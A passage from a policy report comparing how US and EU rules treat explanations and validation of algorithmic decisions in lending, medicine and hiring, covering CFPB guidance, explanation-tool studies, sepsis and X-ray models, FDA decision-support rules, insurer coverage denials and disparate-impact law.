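The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too complex for them to understand. A lender that can't produce the reasons therefore can't lawfully use the model for credit decisions. The CFPB added in a footnote that lenders who explain a model through an approximation must validate its accuracy, but didn't say how.

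CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders not to choose the closest reason from the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample form if it didn't match what the model had used. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

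In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with many other documents. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) describes the withdrawals as a shift toward regulatory restraint. The regulation and its comments stayed in force. The circulars had never created legal duties of their own, and the profession example follows fairly directly from the "age of automobile" comment, so a court could reach the same result today. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal law. The more significant loss is probably the footnote on validation. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, but they no longer have specific federal instructions to test the method that produces them.

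### How well software picks the reasons

Researchers had already shown that such testing was possible. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, evaluated explanation tools for lenders in a project run by the nonprofit FinRegLab with Stanford researchers. They used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build two simple models and two complex ones with hundreds of factors. They then collected four reasons for refusing each of 3,000 credit card applicants from five technology companies and four open-source tools. One of the complex models had estimated each applicant's default risk at above 10%, the study's cut-off for refusal.

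Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the lookalike test, they find another applicant who closely matches the refused one on the four named factors and check whether the model also refuses that person. At the example lender, everyone who shares Ana's late payment and high utilisation also fails. But if the lender had named her late payment and new job, some of her lookalikes would have scored 640 and passed, showing that the notice had left out something important. In the change test, they improve the four named factors and check whether the applicant now passes.

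| Reasons chosen by | Complex models: lookalikes who passed | Complex models: passed after the change | Logistic regression: lookalikes who passed | Logistic regression: passed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For the complex models, LIME was barely better than picking factors at random. It did much better on logistic regression, which suits its method of fitting a weighted sum. Small setup choices also mattered. Two SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their contribution, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the risk, so they could list something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. With these tools, 15% to 24% of lookalikes passed.

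Tools that did well on these tests still often gave different reasons. For the complex models, two SHAP tools that ranked contributions to risk shared an average of 1.8 of their four factors. Grouping related factors under headings such as "credit utilisation" raised this to 2.25. Lenders already group factors this way when they turn a model's inputs into the phrases on a notice, so the reasons applicants see would agree somewhat more than the raw results suggest, but would be less detailed.

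The lookalike test also doesn't show that a factor caused a refusal, because a factor that is only correlated with the real cause can still identify other people whom the model refuses. The credit bureau hid some of the factors' names, so the researchers could not test the wording of an actual notice. The study therefore supports using some SHAP tools to draw up a shortlist of reasons, but a lender would still have to check that each reason is true.

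Blattner and colleagues also asked companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per applicant, and 80% of applicants would have passed after making them. For boosted trees, they suggested an average of 62 changes, and only 36% would have passed. One company's suggestions would have got 98% of applicants past the boosted-tree model, but they averaged 235 changes per applicant, and 28% of those changes were larger than any that real borrowers had made in a year. Applicants can't use advice like that. Some of the changes would happen together, since paying down one card improves several measures of debt, but the tests treated each factor separately.

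FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a follow-up policy analysis published in December, suggested that adjusting regulation for machine learning could also fix old problems with earlier credit models. The withdrawal of the circulars moved federal policy in the other direction. Regulation B still has no test for whether the reasons given for a refusal are accurate, although a lender could already run the study's two tests on its own refusals.

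### The end of the effects test

Even accurate reasons can hide a pattern across many applicants. Suppose 10% of applicants from one ethnic group and 30% from another have both a late payment and high utilisation. The example lender would refuse the second group three times as often, but every notice would truthfully give the same reasons, so no recipient could detect the gap from their own notice.

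Regulation B used to include an "effects test", also known as disparate-impact liability. Under this test, a lender could break the law with a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy couldn't meet as well. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July removed the test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise this kind of liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

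The legal dispute is over whether Congress intended an effects test. The old regulation relied on evidence that it did, but the CFPB now says the statute doesn't provide for one. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. It was the second suit against the rule, and neither appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

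The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015, so mortgage lenders still risk such claims. State laws may also apply. But for card issuers and many other lenders, the rule removes an important reason to look for fairer models. Blattner and colleagues found that such searches can succeed using automated methods that consider fairness while building the model. These methods balanced fairness and accuracy much better than dropping the few factors that contributed most to group differences, which hardly improved fairness and made predictions significantly worse.

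### What bank supervisors check

Bank supervisors have their own reasons to care whether anyone understands a model. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued non-binding guidance, SR 26-2, to replace their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. Under SR 26-2, banks should assess whether a model is conceptually sound. When examining the underlying theory isn't practical, their options include using "interpretability measures" and comparing the model with other models. The guidance doesn't specify which interpretability measures to use.

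SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it mainly protects the bank. A model that predicts defaults well but produces refusal notices with false reasons could count as low-risk unless the notices led to fines or lawsuits. The guidance also applies to models that banks buy from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank should learn how such a model was designed, what data went into it and how well it performs.

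The guidance excludes both generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Regulation B excludes neither. A bank that used a language model to assess applications would have no specific federal guidance on validating the model, but would still have to give every refused applicant accurate reasons. The model's own account of its decision might not provide them.

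In a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. This is reasonable for a bank's internal forecasts, where mistakes mostly harm the bank. It is harder to accept for refusals, because the bank gets most of the benefit from the better predictions while the applicant loses the explanation.

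### The European right to ask how

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more demanding right. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

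The directive applies when the assessment merely "involves" automated processing. If a loan officer at the example lender read Ana's whole file and gave her score only modest weight, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions might not apply, even after the SCHUFA ruling, but the lender would still owe her an explanation under the directive. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000, and its details can vary by country because each member state writes it into national law.

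In the United States, a refused applicant usually gets the reasons without asking, and the lender's duty to give them applies even if no computer was involved. But the notice can consist of three or four bare phrases. A European borrower has to ask, and should then learn how the factors affected the result and have a person review the decision. Ana would be best served by having both the main reasons in the refusal letter and a right to a fuller account if she wanted to challenge them.

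### What a higher standard would add

A lender could go well beyond Regulation B with existing methods. The table lists what the lender would add to its files and the main drawback of each item.

| Item | US federal rules now | Higher standard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method for choosing reasons | One of two comparisons, or similar results | Comparison group and treatment of joint penalties, fixed in advance | Little money, but the lender loses discretion |
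| Check that reasons are true | Reasons must be accurate; no set test | Rerun the model for every refusal with the named factors changed | Computing, and staff to investigate failures |
| How factors counted | Not required under Regulation B | Direction and size of each main factor, with the score and pass mark | Reveals part of the model |
| Way to get approved | Not required | One tested change, honoured for a stated period | Lender bears the risk if conditions worsen |
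| Evidence for the rule | Non-binding guidance, mainly for large banks | Repayment records that support each main deduction | Losses on trial loans |
| Readable alternative | Not required | Accuracy of the best readable model on the same loans | Building and testing a second model |
| Effects on groups | No effects test under Regulation B | Refusal rates by group, and a search for fairer rules | Obtaining group data, and legal exposure |

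Checking the reasons takes little computing time. If a notice names four factors, each can keep its value or change to a comparison value, which gives 16 versions of the application. A lender with 100,000 refusals a year would need 1.6 million model runs. At the speeds that Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured in their heart-attack study, these would take about two seconds with an additive model and just under six hours with the best pretrained one. A credit model with more inputs would take longer, but computing time is not a good excuse for sending out unchecked reasons. Staff time would cost more, especially if many notices failed the check.

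Group data would be harder to get. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking applicants about race, so researchers often estimate it from names and addresses. These estimates are wrong for some people and can distort the measured gap. Lenders are also discouraged from looking for a gap because someone could use a record of a large one against them in court. A regulator could reduce that risk by protecting lenders that test their models and fix what they find.

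The most expensive item is evidence for the rule itself. The example lender refuses everyone with both a late payment and high utilisation, so it has no repayment records to show whether the extra 50 points are right. To find out, it could approve 200 such applicants at random for loans of $5,000. If 20% defaulted and the lender lost 60% of each defaulted loan, the trial would cost $120,000, less the interest from the 160 people who repaid. The true default rate would then probably be between about 14% and 26%, which is precise enough to rule out 10% but not 17%. Borrowers who default would also suffer, so the lender should keep the loans small and exclude anyone who clearly can't afford one. A small lender might see only a few dozen suitable applicants a year, and would have to run the trial for several years or share results with other lenders.

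## Health: evidence of performance and the clinician's judgement

US lenders have to tell applicants why they were refused, but medicine has never required a similar account of how a treatment works. Regulators approve drugs that do well in clinical trials even when nobody knows the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder.

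### The case for validation over explanation

The philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs as examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong, so doctors should judge a model by whether it is accurate and reliable at a specific task. The treatment of heart-attack survivors in the 1980s supports his argument. Doctors gave them drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. The reasoning was plausible, but a randomised trial found in 1989 that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

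In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue on more practical grounds that thorough testing is a better safeguard than explanations for decisions about individual patients. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a heat map highlights part of one lung. The doctor can't tell whether the model responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart or something in the image unrelated to disease, and may assume that it responded to what a doctor would look for. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that such methods can help developers audit a model.

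Babic, Gerke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). They object to post-hoc explanations, which they think give doctors a false sense of understanding, but not to models that people can read directly. They advise regulators to concentrate on evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Drug trials, however, usually measure what happens to patients. Most AI devices reach the US market because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, often without a trial of that kind. A tablet also has the same ingredients in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on local scanners, laboratory routines and record-keeping. Anyone who accepts London's argument should therefore want more testing than hospitals now do. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found in a national survey that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models.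 Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Testing can also miss a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Guessing "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai image and no NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have achieved an AUC of 0.861.

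The networks could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps showed that they used the corners of the images, where technicians place metal markers to show left and right. The network trained on images from both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

The outside test revealed the drop in performance, and the heat maps suggested a cause. Outside tests don't always expose shortcuts, though. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined models that detected COVID-19 on X-rays and found that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. If staff everywhere use portable scanners for the sickest patients, a model that recognises portable scanners will look accurate everywhere. The researchers conclude that explainability should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

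That is a strong argument for having specialists look for shortcuts before a hospital uses a model, which Ghassemi and colleagues would accept. The pneumonia model's mistake about asthma supports the same conclusion. But the argument goes too far if it means giving every doctor a heat map.

### Liability and consent

Doctors have a personal reason to want explanations, because they may be liable for what they do with a model's advice. Price, Gerke and Cohen analysed US negligence law in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They found that a doctor who provides standard care is generally safe from liability, even if a model correctly recommended something else, but one who follows an unusual recommendation and harms the patient may be liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned, so patients lose the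 benefit when a model's recommendation is better than standard care.

A faithful explanation might help a doctor defend an unusual choice, but so might evidence that the model is right 95% of the time for similar patients. Neither protects the doctor much unless courts and professional bodies accept it as a reason to depart from standard care.

*Computer Knows Best?* (McDougall, 2019) discusses systems that rank cancer treatments. Ranking them by expected survival puts living longer ahead of avoiding pain or staying out of hospital, and a patient might disagree with that priority. To consent properly, the patient needs to know what the ranking is meant to maximise and what the alternatives would mean for them. Neither a list of the model's most important inputs nor its accuracy would provide that information.

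### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) carried out the outside test mentioned earlier, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It raised alerts during 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. It identified 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

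This model was a form of logistic regression, so anyone with access to its weights could have read them. One of its inputs was the patient's antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model's output partly reflected suspicions they already had. Here, too, reading the formula could have revealed a problem that the developer's accuracy figures did not show, but the formula was proprietary.

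Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted trees that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
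|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version of Epic's sepsis model, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version was better at every site, but Epic also changed the inputs and the definition of sepsis and added local tuning, so the improvement doesn't show that boosted trees are better than logistic regression for sepsis.

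The thresholds matter more to a hospital than the AUCs. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory. If Michigan used that threshold instead of 14, it would catch fewer cases. False alarms are also still common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues' 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases, although it is hard for any model to give advance warning about someone who arrives with sepsis.

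The definition of sepsis was another limitation. A patient counted as a case only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so cases that nobody recognised or treated were missed. An alert could also cause a patient to be counted by prompting a doctor to order both. The rate of recorded sepsis didn't change significantly after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

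None of these figures show whether alerts help patients. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested this in an emergency department at MetroHealth, using the first version of the model. They randomly assigned 598 patients to usual care, either alone or with a warning flag and a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 in the other, and patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. A mediocre predictor can therefore be useful if a pharmacist acts on its alerts. But the trial took place at one site, and it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model rather than the pharmacist.

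### Language models and reworded questions

Medical language models do well on exam questions, so researchers have tested whether this holds when the wording changes. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect treatment, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. Four models became 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home, which is dangerous for those who need urgent care.

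Irrelevant information has a similar effect. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added distracting sentences to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, for example by using a medical word in a non-medical sense. Accuracy fell by as much as 17.9%. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 68 exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that had reasoned its way to the original answer should have chosen the new option. Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 percentage points across six models. Two of the models built for step-by-step reasoning lost the least, though the smallest drop amounts to only six of the 68 answers.

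Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models with users in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, who received descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a model. One reply correctly recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

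Most of the models in these studies are out of date, but the methods are still useful. A hospital can take its own patients' messages, change details that should not matter, and count how often the model's advice changes. It should repeat this test whenever the supplier updates the model.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Clinicians are supposed to catch a model's mistakes, and explanations are supposed to help them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure from written cases with chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see the predictions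 with heat maps as explanations.

Each clinician saw predictions from a sound model and from a deliberately biased one. The biased model, for instance, predicted pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted parts of the image that had little to do with the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Prediction | Without heat map | With heat map |
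|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction, so a modest benefit is possible, but heat maps fell far short of eliminating the harm. The clinicians worked online on written cases and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague, and a model's mistakes in practice might be less blatant than a rule about age. The study also tested only heat maps, which Ghassemi and colleagues regard as particularly uninformative.

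Later experiments give little reason to expect other explanation formats to work better. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice, which was explained either by highlighting the relevant part of the image or by showing similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with past cases. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with highlighting and 26.1% with past cases. Highlighting made physicians more likely to accept good advice, but most failed to reject bad advice with either type of explanation.

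Written reasons may be no safer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed training in AI, access to a language model's recommendations on six written cases. The researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations for half of the physicians, whose diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the wrong answer, because the physicians saw both. It does suggest that a short course in AI isn't enough protection.

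These results fit the general finding that seeing how a model works doesn't make people better at catching its large mistakes. They don't show whether explanations help clinicians who use the same tool every day and learn how it tends to behave, because a one-off experiment can't measure that.

### When US law relies on the clinician's review

US law nevertheless relies heavily on clinicians to review software's advice. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, sets out how the agency interprets the exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

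1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

Much of what the FDA recommends for meeting the fourth condition, which sounds like a demand for explainability, is evidence of performance. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and that the software point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. The FDA also says doctors will benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, but developers may use other approaches. A developer could therefore try to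 qualify a proprietary black box without revealing how it combines its inputs.

Under FDA guidance, urgent tools can't qualify for exemption from device regulation, because the agency thinks a clinician would not have time to review the basis for their recommendations. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid device regulation in practice, but it remains a device if it predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. By that reasoning, most sepsis alerts should count as devices, however clear their explanations are. The guidance is not binding, and a developer could argue for a different reading of the statute.

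The 2026 guidance also relaxes the third condition. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, even though a single answer is easier to follow without thinking than a list of options.

The exemption makes sense for software that looks up a guideline, because a doctor can read the guideline, but much less sense for a statistical model. The FDA doesn't check whether exempt software works, on the grounds that a clinician can review it. Yet in the experiments above, clinicians with unlimited time and an explanation still followed bad advice. A developer who wants this exemption for a statistical model should have to show that clinicians catch the model's errors. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases.

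### Devices that change after approval

AI that counts as a medical device needs FDA authorisation unless it belongs to an exempt low-risk category. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asks developers to report performance for relevant groups of patients and to plan how they will monitor it after launch, but it does not require that people be able to interpret the model.

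Approved models used to be hard to update regularly, because a significant change could require a new submission. Congress addressed this in 2022 by allowing predetermined change control plans. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a developer could get advance permission to retrain an X-ray model for new scanners, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of fractures in a reserved set of images.

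The reserved images stop being a reliable test if the developer uses them too often. If a worthless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new images, and the developer should report failed attempts too.

### The end of the federal label

Another federal rule covered predictive tools that the FDA had not reviewed. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, how well it performed and how its developer would monitor it.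 HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists unsuitable uses and descriptions of the training and test data among the attributes. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to nutrition labels.

ONC is now abolishing the model card requirement, although it removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria rather than the 34 it first proposed. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the main effective date as 28 December 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor drift and manage risk.

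Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first reason is true but weak. A doctor on shift was never going to read 31 facts about an alert, but the people who choose and check the hospital's software needed them, as some public commenters pointed out. The third reason fails for predictive tools that the FDA doesn't review, because a non-discrimination rule doesn't cover whether a tool works.

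A card gave the hospital something to test against, but it could not have replaced local testing, as the different sepsis thresholds show. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist on it.

### When an insurer refuses to pay

The case for validation over explanation doesn't extend to insurance. An insurer that refuses to pay for treatment applies the terms of a policy to the facts about a patient. The patient may want to dispute either, and a model's accuracy figure doesn't let them do so. Coverage refusals therefore have more in common with credit refusals than with diagnosis.

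US law requires employer health plans to give the specific reasons for refusing coverage and identify the plan terms behind the decision. If a plan says that treatment isn't medically necessary, it must explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge. Since January 2026, federal rules have also required Medicare Advantage plans (the private alternative to standard Medicare) and several other types of insurer to give a specific reason when they refuse to authorise treatment in advance, except when the treatment is a drug.

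Separate rules restrict how health insurers use algorithms in coverage decisions. Medicare Advantage plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and a suitable health professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. A similar California law, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits in 2025. State laws mostly can't regulate Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, so many patients depend on the federal rules.

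A professional's signature can be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months using a matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the program was for routine checks and did not deny patients care. Whatever the program's purpose, 1.2 seconds is too little time to consider an individual's circumstances.

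The best-known lawsuit concerns UnitedHealth and nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. Families allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off payment, and that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed but dismissed others because Medicare law overrides them.

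The 90% figure covers only refusals that patients appealed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients did so. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all refusals is probably below 90%. It could still be very high, and only the insurer has the records to find out.

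Medicare's WISeR pilot is testing AI in advance authorisation in six states. Nonalgorithmic describes records from the pilot's first three months, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved.

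That may not be an error rate, because a system designed to approve easy requests and send the rest to a person would produce the same numbers. The records show that the human review mattered, but not whether the remaining 16% deserved refusal. This is worrying because the vendors are paid partly from the savings on refused care.

A proper refusal letter would state the policy term, the fact about the patient that fails to meet it, and the evidence that would change the decision. "Predicted length of stay: 14 days" includes none of these. The prediction is based on what happened to other people, while the policy presumably covers care for as long as this patient needs it.

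### What a higher standard would require

Before a hospital starts using a model, it should run the model on its own patients and record the output without showing it to anyone who treats them. The hospital would need about 370 sepsis cases to estimate, within 5 percentage points, the share that a model catches. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months, so it could collect 370 in about five weeks. A hospital with 20 cases a month would need a year and a half, and longer to get reliable figures for separate groups of patients. Small hospitals should therefore be able to pool their results with similar ones.

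Specialists should use the same period to check whether the model relies on shortcuts, by inspecting its workings if they are interpretable and by altering its inputs if they aren't. For an X-ray model, they could cover the corners of the images and see whether the diagnoses change. The hospital should also ask a sample of its clinicians to work through cases that contain planted errors. If the clinicians miss most of the errors, the hospital should not count their review as a safeguard, and should either redesign the display or limit the model to uses where a mistake does little harm.

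Once the model is live, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. An alert that leads to early treatment may prevent the illness it predicted, and will then look like a false alarm. To measure the model's effect on patients, a group of hospitals could introduce it ward by ward in random order and compare outcomes. But a standard trial to detect a fall in sepsis deaths from 10% to 9% would need about 27,000 patients with sepsis, more than three times as many as in all four health systems in the 2026 Epic study. A single hospital can realistically measure intermediate results, such as the time to antibiotics. National studies, partly funded by regulators or insurers, should measure the effect on deaths.

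The hospital should also record which alerts staff overrode and what happened to those patients. If staff override almost every alert, the model is wasting their time. The hospital should repeat the planted-error test if they override almost none, because a low override rate doesn't prove that the model is always right. It should also set in advance the performance level below which it will turn the model off, and authorize someone to do so without the vendor's agreement.

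## Hiring: relevance to the job and equal treatment

US employers can usually reject an applicant without giving a reason. But if their selection method excludes one group much more often than another, they may have to prove that the method relates to the job. This evidence is more like a hospital's validation study than the letter a lender sends to explain why it refused credit.

The requirement that hiring criteria be relevant to the job comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. These criteria disproportionately excluded Black workers and applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Giving everyone it turned down a true explanation would not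 have changed the result.

In 1991, Congress wrote the effects test for hiring into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Only Congress or the courts can remove it, whereas an agency could delete the effects test in lending because it was in a regulation. To bring a claim, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective and less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

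A black-box model makes the first step harder because the applicant may be unable to say which part of it caused the harm. But if the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the statute allows the applicant to challenge the whole process as one practice.

### Three ways to validate a selection method

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978, set out how to prove that a selection procedure is job-related. According to the National Law Review, the Guidelines define "selection procedure" broadly enough to include AI screening tools. The Guidelines accept three kinds of study. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that criticizes the Guidelines, defines all three.

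Suppose the example lender is hiring customer-service staff. A criterion-related study would test whether applicants' scores predict an important part of their later work, such as how many complaints they resolve. A content study would show that the test is a representative sample of the job, for instance because applicants answer a real complaint. A construct study would show that the test measures a characteristic, such as patience, and that the characteristic matters for success in the job.

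A criterion-related study is usually the natural choice for a model that ranks résumés, because the model is not a sample of the work. If the true correlation between score and performance is 0.2, the lender needs about 194 employees for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take almost ten years at 20 hires a year. The Guidelines let employers run joint studies or use someone else's under certain conditions, which is the realistic route for a small firm. The lender also never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, just as it never learns whether Ana would have repaid.

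Developers can train a model on past hiring decisions instead of waiting for data on job performance, but the model then learns what recruiters liked. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Such a tool could accurately predict Amazon's past choices without predicting who would be good at the job.

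### Whether the Guidelines still apply

The Guidelines still appear to be in force in early December 2026, though probably not for long. The law firm Ogletree reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts in November, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. The record-keeping rules are on a slower schedule, and DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the government renewed their approval in June, until June 2029. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

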